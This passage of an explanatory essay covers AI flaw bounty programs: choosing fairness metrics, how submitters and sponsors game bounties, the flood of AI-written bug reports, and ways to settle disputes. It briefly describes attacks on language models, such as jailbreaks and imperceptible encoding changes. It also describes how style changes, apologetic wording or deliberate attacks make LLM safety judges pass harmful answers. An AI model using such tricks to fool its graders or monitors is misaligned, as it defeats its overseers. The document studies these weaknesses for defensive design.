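The city may become stricter. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. By November 2026 the department also had more money and staff and a commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

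The Comptroller's review suggests that a bounty program could pay people to check published audits against the legal formula. They could report an impact ratio of 1.2 as an error without a theory of fairness, because the definition doesn't allow it. But the program would pay only for faults in the audits, so someone who thought that the impact ratio was the wrong measure, or that the law should cover disability and age as well as race and sex, couldn't claim a bounty.

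### Letting affected people choose

The people a system may harm could choose the metric themselves. *Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop on this idea at a 2022 conference on fairness in computing. Some of the organisers had taken part in Twitter's challenge and thought its rubric missed common harms to queer people. The organisers asked nine teams, most with three to five members, to design something better in three-hour sessions. The six in-person teams began with a particular AI system, listed the harms it might cause and tried to devise a way to measure them. The three online teams revised an existing scheme.

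The organisers had hoped for better rubrics, but many of the participants' objections were to the bounties themselves. One team asked, "Who gets to decide the 'normative' notion of fairness?" A participant proposed replacing a single severity scale with a framework for creating scales, because people inside an institution may believe they are doing good while the families they deal with see severe harm. Others wanted a coalition of researchers and affected communities to run bounties, with communities able to veto a system entirely. Six teams raised the risks of taking part. For example, reporting a harm could reveal that the person reporting it is gay or transgender.

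The discussions also showed why members of a community might disagree about a metric meant to protect them. To compare error rates by gender, a sponsor has to put each person in a gender category. One team observed that some queer people find it affirming to link their identity to a recognized category, while others find gender categories inherently oppressive. Another pointed out that fixed labels become wrong as people's identities change.

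Dennler and colleagues conclude that bounties cannot be effective audits unless the affected communities own them. The workshop provides limited support for such a strong claim. Only two of the nine teams discussed ownership and incentives, and nobody tried a community-owned bounty. Dennler and colleagues also acknowledge that the participants were English-speaking conference attendees with technical knowledge, so other queer people may want something different.

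A community that wants to set a metric could start with concrete choices instead of formulas. Suppose a panel member considers two tools equally good, one with 100 wrong flags and 100 missed cases, and the other with 40 wrong flags and 130 missed cases. That person accepts 30 more missed cases in exchange for 60 fewer wrong flags, so they weigh one missed case the same as two wrong flags. The sponsor could use this weight in the loss function of an automatic check.

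Panel members will probably weight missed cases differently. If half of them count a missed case as equal to one wrong flag and half count it as equal to four, the average is 2.5, which nobody on the panel chose. Instead of averaging, the sponsor could test each report at both ends of the range. A replacement with 60 fewer wrong flags and ten more missed cases is an improvement at every weight from one to four, so the program can pay for it. A strict dominance rule would reject it because missed cases rose. But a replacement with 60 fewer wrong flags and 30 more missed cases is better at a weight of one and worse at a weight of four, so the sponsor can't tell from the panel's answers whether it deserves payment.

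## How do submitters and sponsors game these programs?

Once a program has decided what it pays for, some submitters look for the easiest report that meets the rule, and some sponsors look for reasons not to pay. AI flaw bounties are too new to have produced much evidence of either, so most of it comes from security bounties.

### Choosing what to show

The simplest way to make a model look bad is to run many prompts and report only the failures. At DEF CON, the organisers' log prevented this, though participants could still pick prompts that were likely to fail.

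Security has a similar problem with unrealistic inputs. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free data-transfer tool with many billions of installations. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) complains that AI tools find strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use but that make curl do something unexpected. Reproducing the behaviour doesn't show that it matters. Stenberg aims to reject more reports of problems that don't hurt any user or existing application. For an AI flaw, drawing fresh prompts from a declared population guards against unrealistic inputs.

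Submitters can also choose the metric after seeing the results. Declaring a claim in advance prevents this when there are hidden data, but under a rubric submitters can still pick the classification that scores higher. In Twitter's challenge, mattjdavis published the language report's scores under both possible classifications, but a less candid submitter could have submitted only the higher one. Judges can avoid this by classifying the harm before seeing the submitter's own score.

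If software grades the reports, submitters can exploit its mistakes. For example, a program using the tool that flagged refusals for mentioning bombs would reward people for collecting refusals. Before paying, the sponsor could guard against this by having people relabel a random sample of the flagged answers.

Human graders can be misled too. In *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, the security company Sophos describes a report so vivid that its engineers spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce a problem that turned out to be made up. Sophos recommends automatically running each submitted attack on a clean copy of the product before anyone reads the report. It also suggests planting decoys, plausible but fake flaws that genuine research shouldn't turn up, to identify people who submit without checking.

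### Splitting a flaw and racing to report it

If a program pays per report, a submitter can earn more by splitting one flaw across several reports. According to Michael Skelton of Bugcrowd, cited by Sophos, skilled researchers now find a single way around an authorization check and use AI to repeat it across a customer's systems. Each result may be a real vulnerability that needs fixing, but the program could pay many times for one discovery.

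To avoid this, Google's reviewers treat two bugs as duplicates if they find the same underlying problem behind both (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025, *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*). Grouping by cause is harder with an AI model. Suppose three reports show that a hiring assistant ranks women too low for jobs in engineering, finance and management. If the training data caused all three, they could count as one flaw, but by that rule almost every other bias in the model could count as part of the same flaw. A program could instead group reports that a single repair would fix, although usually only the sponsor can test that.

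The certificate method largely avoids the problem because it pays for reductions in overall error. Splitting a group into two separate parts divides the payment without increasing it, and each part may fall below the threshold.

Security bug bounties usually pay only the first person to report a bug. This prevents two people from being paid for the same flaw, but it also rewards haste. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) points out that the race often produces reports that lack essential details, and that platforms differ in how they treat duplicates. Ordinary bug tracking, by contrast, encourages people to reproduce each other's reports.

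Some proposed schemes raise the reward over time, because each new bug is harder to find. As Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) explain in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, a submitter then wants to report early, but not too early. Suppose a reward starts at $500 and grows by $50 a day, and there is a 5% chance each day that someone else reports the flaw. Reporting at once earns $500, while waiting nine or ten days earns about $599 on average but leaves the flaw open longer.

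The race to report first is a bigger problem for AI flaws because statistical evidence takes time to collect. If a rival had submitted a complete report while Shea-Blymyer was still adding prompts to the report on legal advice, the judges would have had to decide which one counted as first. Counting from the first draft encourages people to submit thin reports to hold a place, but waiting for a complete report favours whoever can run tests fastest. A program could split one payment between the first person to describe a flaw and the first to prove it, at no extra cost to the sponsor.

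Honest duplicate reports are also becoming more common. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) attributes duplicates to several people running the same tools. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* lists "anti-squatting rules" for new programs among the company's recent controls, presumably to stop people from claiming flaws before doing the work.

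### Inflating severity and multiplying accounts

Because payment usually depends on severity, submitters have a reason to exaggerate it. Stenberg says it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. Over the last few years, the curl team could quickly tell that more than 90% of submissions were below high severity.

Sponsors usually counter this by setting the severity themselves, but they save money by setting it low. Piao and colleagues note that earlier studies consistently found that severity disputes, slow responses and limited feedback frustrate bug hunters. Published precedents help both submitters and sponsors. The curl team often reviews how it judged recent vulnerabilities, and an AI program could publish scored examples for the same purpose.

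Bans and limits apply to accounts, so a submitter can get around them by opening another account. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg writes that a lower reputation score hardly threatens new users, who can create another account the following week. Submitters can also use several accounts together. With ten, they would get ten times as many guesses against an automatic check that has a daily limit per account, and with fifty, they could make false complaints look like a pattern.

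Bugcrowd permanently bans accounts for "submission farming" and considers reinstating one only after checking that an individual runs it. It has since started requiring identity verification before anyone can submit to the bounty programs it manages.

Some submitters may exploit a flaw before collecting a bounty for it. In 2022 Sophos paid a pseudonymous researcher $20,000 for reporting a flaw and later found that attackers had been exploiting it before the report arrived. The researcher claimed to be in Japan, but the device's internet address was in China. Sophos says it can't definitively connect the report to the attacks, but it raises the possibility that someone used the flaw and then sold it.

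### Why submitters don't check their reports

Much of the waste in bounty programs requires no dishonesty. In *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016) model a submitter who divides their time between finding possible flaws and checking them. The program pays b for each valid report and nothing for the rest. If the submitter has D findings and a share Φ of them are valid, they earn:

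b × Φ × D

Checking doesn't change this amount, because the submitter can send in everything and let the sponsor sort it out. Since checking takes time, the submitter profits most by not checking at all.

In the paper's numerical example, one finding in five is valid, a valid report is worth 10 to the sponsor, and processing any report costs 1. The best bounty for the sponsor is 2.07. When submitters send every finding unchecked, the sponsor gains an average of 0.2 × (10 − 2.07) − 1 = 0.59 per finding. If submitters checked their findings and sent only the valid ones, the sponsor would gain an average of 0.2 × (10 − 2.07 − 1) = 1.39 per finding. The submitter's average income is 0.41 per finding either way.

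Laszka and colleagues compared three remedies in a simulation where some submitters were better at checking than others. Accepting reports only from people with a good enough record of valid reports raised the sponsor's gain by up to 31%. Capping the number of reports raised it by up to 13%, and deducting money for invalid reports raised it by up to 52%. Deductions did best because each submitter could decide how much checking was worthwhile, instead of having to meet a common standard. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, and all three remedies could drive people away if the bounty was too low.

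HackerOne reported that 54% of submissions were invalid before it began working to improve quality, and that accuracy requirements and rate limits brought this down to around 25%. The figures don't show how many valid reports it lost as a result.

If an AI flaw bounty deducts money for rejected arguments, submitters will avoid contested harms and report data leaks instead, because they can check whether a model gives women lower scores but not whether the judges will consider the difference unfair. A program could limit deductions to false or irreproducible evidence, so that submitters lose nothing when an argument fails to persuade the judges.

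Higher rewards can improve what people submit. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied the company's July 2024 decision to raise its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 while leaving the lowest tier unchanged. The average payment per bug rose by 177%, and the number of bugs rose by 37%, from about 35 to 48 a month. Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, and bugs in the most sensitive systems rose by three a month. Google's programs with unchanged rewards had no significant increase.

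The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues caution that outside events may explain some of the change. They counted only confirmed, non-duplicate vulnerabilities, so their results don't show whether higher rewards also attracted more worthless reports.

### The flood of AI-written reports

That study ended in 2024, before AI-written reports became common. By 2025 they were overwhelming curl, where some members of the security team have perhaps three hours a week for the project. Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed bounties for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

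The project also left HackerOne but returned on March 1, still without payments, as Stenberg (2026) explained in *curl security moves again*. The invented reports had largely stopped by April. But in *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) said that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that 15–16% were confirmed as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026) in *26th May 2026*, Stenberg called the pressure on the team unprecedented.

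Ending payments may have helped, but it was probably not the only cause. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, which suggests that the tools had improved. Google's experience suggests that money still matters. In March it began to require stronger proof for its open-source bounty, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). The pause on product vulnerabilities followed on October 1. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the company as saying the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

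The difficulty for curl is now deciding which real problems count as vulnerabilities. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from recent months. The reports were typically accurate, but the tools were still bad at telling vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs.

Money can't be the only reason for overclaiming, because it also happens when no bounty is at stake. In November, the curl project received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email from a free Anthropic scanning service it had enrolled in. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and classed three as not even bugs. The last was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The confirmation rate was low partly because curl had recently raised its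 standard for a low-severity vulnerability.

Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity problems in public, so that more people can help assess them. Reports have kept arriving in large numbers. In the December 5, 2026 issue of his weekly email, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg wrote that the scanner had just sent another 25 findings and that the team had put them off until after its next release.

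The platforms have mostly responded with restrictions and automation. Bugcrowd suspends accounts for 30 days after ten invalid reports in a row and limits submissions from accounts with poor records. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* says the company validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours in October, despite record volume. It calls January 2026 a "human-only submission era" and dates the change to February, which is hard to reconcile with curl's complaints about AI-generated reports in 2025.

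Some sponsors have cut or paused rewards. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that Google cut some individual rewards and now prefers concise reports with little more than a way to reproduce the bug. The Internet Bug Bounty, which funded rewards for open-source projects, paused its payouts. HackerOne said this was because AI had shifted the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

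### When a plausible report costs almost nothing

Suppose an AI agent can write a report for ten cents, and one report in 200 earns $500. Someone who submits 1,000 reports spends $100 and earns $2,500. If the sponsor spends $50 reviewing each report, it pays $52,500 in total for five flaws. The submitter would still break even if only one report in 5,000 succeeded, so rejecting nearly everything doesn't discourage them.

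Security programs can filter out many bad reports by running the submitted attack. This works less well for AI flaws, because an agent can easily produce thousands of real, reproducible bad outputs. A program would then have curl's current problem on a larger scale, with accurate reports that may not describe anything worth paying for. Before agents were a concern, the $50 tier for single prompts at DEF CON attracted mostly jailbreaks. In the 2023 classroom experiment, one team's automated search produced nearly half of all submissions.

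*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) predicts that unproven reports will lose value and tested reports that help with the repair will earn more. For AI flaws, the sponsor can also use agents to test its own model, so it has little reason to pay for reports of single bad outputs. Outsiders are more useful when they know about a harm that the sponsor hasn't thought to test for, or can explain why a known difference in treatment matters.

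Cheap testing also makes it easier for a sponsor to refuse payment. Programs commonly exclude problems the sponsor already knows about, and a sponsor whose agents have logged a million failures can claim to have known about almost any problem. The sponsor could give the bounty platform a dated list of known flaws before the program opens, so that the platform can check such claims.

### How sponsors avoid paying

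A sponsor can exclude from its scope the harms that would embarrass it most. Piao and colleagues class 39% of the AI companies they studied as restrictive, though most of these had no reporting channel. Companies also have practical reasons for a narrow scope, so it isn't proof of bad faith, but a scope that shrinks just after an awkward report is more suspicious. Piao and colleagues used archived policies and changelogs to identify 205 changes to rules on AI, and outsiders could use the same method to monitor a particular sponsor.

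Sponsors can also call a flaw a feature, or ignore it. Piao and colleagues cite researchers who told several companies that people could attack their language models by imperceptibly changing a text's encoding. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies didn't fix the problem at the time. In security, the CVE Program's appeals process limits how freely sponsors can reject reports. Stenberg says this is why curl can't simply dismiss all low-severity vulnerabilities.

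A sponsor may use a report without paying for it, sometimes for defensible reasons. A bounty limited to vulnerabilities would have paid nothing for the 36 ordinary bugs that Anthropic's scanner found in curl, even though reporting them improved the software. GitHub's *Raising the bar* acknowledges that some reports lead to improvements without showing a meaningful security risk. If the sponsor hosts the AI model, it can also quietly change the model's behaviour and then say that it can't reproduce the problem. A dated log of the original answers protects the submitter. AI Village's rule that a report earns a bounty if it leads to a change in the documentation would also help, if the program extended it to changes in the model.

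Secrecy makes all of this harder to detect. The Parallax's *Bug bounties have bugs of their own* describes a researcher who took part in a company's bounty and then went public about the company's attempts to intimidate him. Secrecy is reasonable while a company prepares a fix, and instructions for making a weapon should stay private for longer. But if the submitter can never speak, no one else can question the sponsor's decision to reject a report. A fixed end date for secrecy, with an exception for the dangerous details, would deal with most cases.

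A small contest can also serve mainly as publicity. Laszka and colleagues point out that a public program can signal a company's commitment to security. The company gets this benefit from announcing the program, even if nobody finds anything. Twitter's challenge might be suspected of being mainly publicity because it covered an algorithm the company was already withdrawing, although Twitter did publish the winning findings.

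Large maximum rewards can also mislead. Sophos advertises up to $80,000, but the largest payment it reports for its three special targets in 2025 was $8,000. Its public program has paid for 1,343 of 7,091 submissions, at an average of about $447. Sophos at least publishes these figures, so submitters can estimate what a report is likely to earn.

### What the countermeasures cost newcomers

Most defences against abusive submitters also affect honest people who are submitting for the first time.

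| Countermeasure | What it prevents | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Full log of prompts and answers | Reporting only the failures | Very little, if the sponsor's system keeps the log |
| Reproducibility threshold | Invented or lucky results | Time and the price of repeated queries |
| Reputation requirement | Careless reports from new accounts | Exclusion until they build a record elsewhere |
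| Refundable deposit | Mass submission | Money in advance, which they may lose |
| Cap on open reports | Mass submission from one account | Very little, apart from any identity check |
| Hidden test | Searching the results for a gap | The skill to write a testable claim |

Reputation requirements are the harshest of these. Node.js, an open-source platform for web applications, announced in *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) that submitters would need a minimum score for the quality of their past reports. New researchers without a score can no longer report through HackerOne and have to contact the project's security team through a chat service. Such a rule can also hurt the sponsor. A few productive newcomers contributed much of the improvement after Google raised its rewards, and a strict reputation requirement might have kept them out.

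Deposits discourage mass submission more precisely. With a $20 deposit, refunded only for valid reports, the submitter who sent 1,000 reports to win $2,500 would lose $19,900 in deposits. An honest newcomer with a 20% chance of success would lose $16 on average, against an expected reward of $100. But some people can't spare $20, and anyone reporting a contested harm would be risking the deposit on the judges' values. Laszka and colleagues mention an early proposal to charge submitters for processing, which programs had not adopted. They say the charge would have deterred many people. Refunding the deposit for every report with genuine evidence would be fairer, but someone would have to review the evidence first.

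A cap on open reports burdens honest people much less, since few newcomers have more than one or two ready at once. In October, curl limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes, whether or not they used AI, according to *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026. A bounty could do the same with reports, but a cap works only if people can't open more accounts. Identity checks make that harder, but they may deter someone whose report would reveal that they are gay or transgender. A platform could verify the person's identity and withhold it from the sponsor.

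A reproducibility threshold costs submitters less if the sponsor pays for the tests. Running 20 prompts 100 times each takes 2,000 queries, which the sponsor could provide free once a short first report looks promising. In security, Stenberg says that AI has reduced the work of producing a demonstration to "a prompt or two", so requiring a demonstration now excludes fewer beginners, but also fewer careless submitters, who can use the same tools.

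## Who should decide a disputed report?

In most bounty programs, the company that would pay for a report also decides whether it deserves payment. Security programs limit this conflict of interest with a shared severity scale and several forms of appeal, but people still disagree, even about ordinary software bugs.

### How consistently experts score severity

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, an assessor answers eight multiple-choice questions. Four are about how hard the attack is: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what access it requires beforehand, and whether anyone else has to take part, for instance by clicking a link. Three are about the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, called scope, is about whether the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component.

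Each answer has a number. A formula multiplies the numbers for the four difficulty questions, combines those for the three kinds of damage, and adds the two results, with an adjustment for scope. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

The answer to a single scoring question can change a report's severity category. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code in a web page, and the code runs in the browser of everyone who visits. Assessors disagree about whether a victim who only opens the page has taken part in the attack. The official examples count this as taking part, which gives a typical flaw of this kind a score of 6.1, or medium. An assessor who disagrees would score it 7.2, or high. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty* recommends paying at least $750 for a medium report on an AI system and $2,000 for a high one, so a disagreement like this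 could change the payment by $1,250.

For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score four vulnerabilities each. When asked where an attacker had to be to exploit a flaw, about 70% gave the official answer for one in Google Chrome and about 60% did for one in Adobe Acrobat. Nine months later, 59 participants scored the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. The researchers had picked questions that experts found troublesome, so assessors probably agree more often on others. The errors had more to do with the questions than with the assessors' experience or knowledge of the documentation, which 30% had never read.

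Training helps somewhat. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018) compared professionals, information security students and computer science students. According to Wunder and colleagues, the computer science students were the least accurate, but the other two groups' scores also varied widely. Allodi and colleagues found that how much professional experience helped depended on the person's mix of skills and the information available.

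Wunder and colleagues surveyed CVSS users and found that 85% considered the system inconsistent and 80% considered it useful. These views are compatible because a shared scale shows assessors where they differ. Two people who score a flaw 6.1 and 7.2 can find the one question they answered differently and look up the official answer. Judges of an AI flaw could use a rubric in the same way, but questions of harm would often have no official answer.

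### Mediation on the bounty platforms

HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation* lets a submitter complain that a company broke a promise in its published rules or departed from broad industry standards. HackerOne first asks the company to try to resolve the matter within three business days. If that fails, HackerOne's mediators may step in. The submitter needs a positive reputation score, which excludes newcomers without a record. HackerOne also won't mediate over a report that closed more than three months ago.

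The mediators can try to persuade a company, but they can't override its security team's assessment, according to an older version of HackerOne's guidance. If HackerOne thinks a company has treated a submitter wrongly, it can pay the submitter from its own Make It Right fund. The fund had paid out $38,650 in 2022 when TechTarget published *Researchers criticize HackerOne over triage, mediation woes*.

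HackerOne told TechTarget that it ruled for the submitter in 74% of valid mediation requests in both 2021 and 2022. Tommy DeVoss, one of the platform's highest earners, said mediation "almost never solves anything". Both could be right, because the figure leaves out requests that HackerOne considered invalid, and a ruling may not change what the company running the bounty does. Katie Moussouris, a former HackerOne executive, called the word "mediation" misleading, since a platform is unlikely to stand up to its own customers. The Algorithmic Justice League likewise concluded that platforms' business models tend to bias their decisions towards those companies.

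Other platforms have added safeguards. Bugcrowd's *Making an Appeal on a Submission* describes a trial feature that sends one appeal per report to a different member of the triage team. Bugcrowd's *Request a Response* lets submitters ask Bugcrowd or the customer to re-evaluate a decision, up to twice per report. The European platform Intigriti goes further. Its *Mediation and compensation process* bars mediators with a conflict of interest, such as former employees of the company. If Intigriti sides with the submitter and the company makes no suitable offer within 30 days, Intigriti pays compensation itself, from up to €100 for a low-severity report to €1,000 for an exceptional one. It may also suspend a program that ignores more than five such rulings in a year.

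These procedures would do little for many AI reports, because the mediator mainly checks whether the company followed its own rules. HackerOne gives "bias without security impact" as an example of something an AI program might exclude, and someone who reported such bias to that program couldn't show that the company had broken its rules. Intigriti won't help with excluded types of flaw either, and it doesn't suggest a reward if the company leaves its code unchanged. A company could therefore accept that its model is biased, decide not to retrain it, and owe nothing. According to *Navigating Hacker Mediations*, HackerOne's mediators all have backgrounds as security analysts, which equips them to judge a data leak but not necessarily whether an answer is discriminatory.

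### Disputes in the CVE catalogue

The CVE Program settles a different kind of dispute, over whether a vulnerability belongs in its catalogue and whether the entry is accurate. Under the policy it adopted in September 2022 (CVE Program, 2022), the organisation responsible for the entry, often the product's supplier, handles the dispute first. It should acknowledge the complaint within three business days and normally decide within five more. The losing side can then appeal through two higher levels, and finally to the Council of Roots, which is made up of the bodies that oversee the program's members and chooses which cases to hear.

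The policy also lets the program keep an entry and mark it "disputed" when a supplier says its product works as intended, a researcher says it is vulnerable, and neither can prove it. According to runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), 120 of the 40,480 entries for 2025 had this mark in early January 2026, and the program had withdrawn only 18 entries after a dispute, compared with 82 for 2024. Disputes are rare, though runZero suggests this may be partly because raising one is so much trouble.

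The curl project's first dispute since it took charge of its own CVE entries shows how slow the process can be. Stenberg recounts in *a CVE dispute* that curl had fixed a bug in how it checked a website's identity but considered an attack too improbable to warrant a CVE entry. The person who reported the bug appealed to MITRE, the organisation that runs one of the program's top-level bodies. MITRE contacted curl in February 2026, asked for its reasons again in May and June, and received much the same answer each time. It sided with curl on June 24, more than four months after its first message. In that time, the developer of a hosted AI model could have replaced the disputed version.

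The CVE Program revised its policy in July 2025 after complaints that the process felt like a "black box", according to *CVE Announce* (2025). Three months later, its board was still divided over what to do with entries that remain disputed permanently. Minutes from the CVE Board (2025) record a suggestion that a group with several perspectives should make the final decision. Others preferred to leave both views on the entry and let users decide what to do. The operator of an AI flaw bounty faces the same choice and must also decide whether to pay.

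### An independent panel

The independent panel that Cattell and colleagues propose would hear appeals against the developer's decisions. Their process gives the developer four grounds for rejecting a report:

- The inputs and outputs don't show what the report claims.
- The behaviour is outside the model's scope.
- The behaviour is consistent with the developer's stated intent.
- The data are incomplete or statistically flawed.

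A submitter can appeal against a rejection on any of these grounds, but the panel is most useful for the last. For example, a developer might promise in a model's card that it answers no more than 10% of medical questions dangerously, and a submitter might send 200 medical questions, of which the model answered 60 dangerously. The developer could reply that the submitter picked unusually hard questions and that the rate in ordinary use is 9%. Outsiders can't check this, and the developer may have been selective about its own sample too.

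In the proposal, the panel can ask the developer for the supporting data. If the data contain trade secrets, the panel and the developer decide together whether the submitter may see them. The panel can reject the report without a public dispute, or accept it if the data don't refute it. This protects confidential information, but a submitter who can't see the evidence can't point out its faults. The panel could reduce this problem by drawing its own sample. A random sample of 400 medical questions from the developer's logs would let it estimate a true rate of 10% to within about three percentage points, and it could tell the submitter how it chose the questions.

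A sponsor that decides alone has some advantages. Its engineers know the system best and can rerun a test within hours, and it doesn't need to give outsiders access to private data. Panels also cost money. If 20 of a program's 200 reports were appealed, and three panel members each spent four hours on every appeal, they would work 240 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $24,000, more than twice the prize pool at DEF CON in 2024.

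Cattell and colleagues expect the workload to be light, because developers and submitters settle most security reports between themselves. This may not hold for AI flaws, because the two sides disagree more often about what counts as a flaw. Cattell and colleagues also suggest that the expert bodies policymakers already plan to set up for AI audits could serve as panels. Each program would then not have to recruit its own panel, but auditors who depend on AI companies for work would also have a conflict of interest.

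The main advantage of an independent panel is that the sponsor can't save money by rejecting a valid report. The panel's expertise helps most in disputes about evidence, where a statistician can tell whether a sample is biased. It helps less in deciding whether a joke about a religion is harmful, and an independent panel may not represent the people the joke is about.

The organisers of the 2024 DEF CON contest heard appeals on site, but no company appears to have adopted the full proposal for a standing AI bounty. The closest working example is in cryptocurrency security, where single bounties can reach millions of dollars. The platform Immunefi first offers mediation, and Immunefi's *Mediation* describes the recommendations as non-binding. If mediation fails and the program has opted in, either side can take the case to the London Chamber of Arbitration and Mediation, whose decision is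 legally binding, according to Tech.eu's *The bug-bounty court bringing order to DeFi* (2025).

LCAM's arbitrators work from documents alone, charge fixed fees, and keep parts of their decisions private, according to Lexis+'s *LCAM Blockchain Expedited Arbitration for Web3 Bug Bounties*. Companies can put the bounty money in a shared account beforehand, and Clifford Chance's *LCAM launches blockchain expedited arbitration rules* (2025) says an arbitrator may be able to release the money. An AI flaw bounty program could copy the deposit and the documents-only procedure, but formal arbitration makes little sense for a $500 report.

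### What a vote does to a contested report

If a panel votes on whether an output is harmful, the size of the panel can decide the result. Suppose 40% of a population finds an output harmful, and the sponsor chooses panel members at random from that population. The table shows how often a majority of the panel would find the output harmful, how often two separate panels would reach different verdicts, and what a submitter would earn on average from a $500 bounty.

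| Panel size | Majority says "harmful" | Two panels disagree | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 48% | $200 |
| 5 | 32% | 43% | $159 |
| 11 | 25% | 37% | $123 |
| 51 | 7% | 14% | $37 |

The verdict of a five-member panel depends heavily on who happens to serve, so submitters benefit from an appeal whatever the merits of their reports. If a submitter who loses can go to a second panel of five, the chance of winning at least once rises from 32% to 53%. A sponsor can avoid this by making the appeal panel larger than the first or by adding the new votes to the old ones.

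A panel of 51 is much more consistent, but it nearly always finds the output acceptable, even though 40% of people disagree. Those people may also be concentrated in one group. If 80% of a group that makes up a fifth of the population finds the output harmful, and 30% of everyone else does, the overall figure is still 40%. A larger panel is then more likely to outvote the group that objects most.

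### Choosing who sits on the jury

A sponsor could instead deliberately choose the makeup of the panel. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) applies a version of this to automated moderation. Its model predicts how each rater in a dataset would judge a comment. The user specifies a jury, for example one with more women and Black jurors for comments that harass those groups, and the system predicts that jury's verdict. When practitioners tried it, the diverse juries they chose changed 14% of the verdicts.

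In the example above, the verdict depends heavily on who sits on the jury. A jury of five with one member from the affected group would find the output harmful about 30% of the time, compared with about 72% for a jury with three. The sponsor has therefore shifted the dispute from the report to the choice of jurors. This is an improvement if the sponsor chooses them before seeing any reports and publishes its reasons. If it chooses them afterwards, it can select jurors who are likely to reach the verdict it wants.

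Later studies suggest that demographic quotas only partly determine how a jury decides. Rastogi and colleagues found that changing the composition of simulated panels changed some verdicts, but Li and colleagues found that raters' backgrounds explained little of their disagreement. Two juries with the same mix of ages, genders and ethnicities could therefore still disagree often. If jurors' votes are predicted, a submitter who loses can also fairly object that no actual person rejected the report.

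If each group gives a separate verdict, the sponsor doesn't have to decide what share of a single panel each group should get. With 25 people from the affected group and 25 from the rest of the population, a majority of the first panel would almost certainly call the output harmful, while a majority of the second would do so only about 2% of the time. The sponsor then knows whom the output harms, which a single vote of 51 people would have hidden. The sponsor still needs a rule for payment when the verdicts differ. Paying whenever any group objects protects minorities, but each additional group raises the chance that a majority of some panel objects by luck, and two groups may want opposite things from the model.

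### Recording the disagreement

A panel could also return a third verdict, that people disagree about the output for reasons the evidence can't settle. The CVE Program's "disputed" mark serves this purpose and involves no payment. Intigriti gives the submitter a €75 voucher when both sides have valid arguments and the outcome is unclear.

The sponsor of an AI flaw bounty could pay $500 multiplied by the share of the panel that finds the output harmful. The submitter in the example would then earn $200 on average, whatever the panel's size. A larger panel would only make the payment more predictable, whereas under majority rule it cuts the average to $37. The submitter would also have less reason to appeal, since changing one vote on a panel of five would add $100 instead of possibly the whole bounty.

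Almost any output offends somebody, so submitters could exploit this scheme by collecting small sums for remarks that 5% of people dislike. Requiring a minimum share of people to object would prevent this, but a report should also qualify if it reaches that share within a single group. Otherwise the rule would again exclude harms to small groups. The sponsor should also make partial payments only when the panel disagrees about values. If the panel is divided because the submitter's data are poor, it should ask for better data.

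Partial payment leaves the sponsor free to keep the behaviour, which some submitters will find unsatisfactory. But publishing the vote and the reasons on each side would let users decide for themselves and give later panels a precedent.

### Automated graders

An AI model can grade a report in seconds for very little money, which is attractive to programs that receive thousands of reports. But high overall agreement between evaluators can be misleading, because most answers are easy to classify. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the evaluators disagreed mainly about the harmful answers.

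Features unrelated to harm also affect the graders' verdicts. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues found that changing the style of models' answers could raise a safety judge's miss rate on harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. Deliberate attacks made some judges classify every harmful answer as safe. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 models as judges of which of two answers was safer. Apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Combining several models' verdicts helped, but didn't remove the problem. A submitter's report could therefore fail because the model apologised while giving dangerous advice.

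Even a perfectly stable grader would be a poor judge of contested harms. If its developers trained it on majority labels, it would behave like a very large panel and rate the output in the example acceptable every time, so any report about that output would fail. This consistency would look like reliability, but the record would not show that 40% disagreed.

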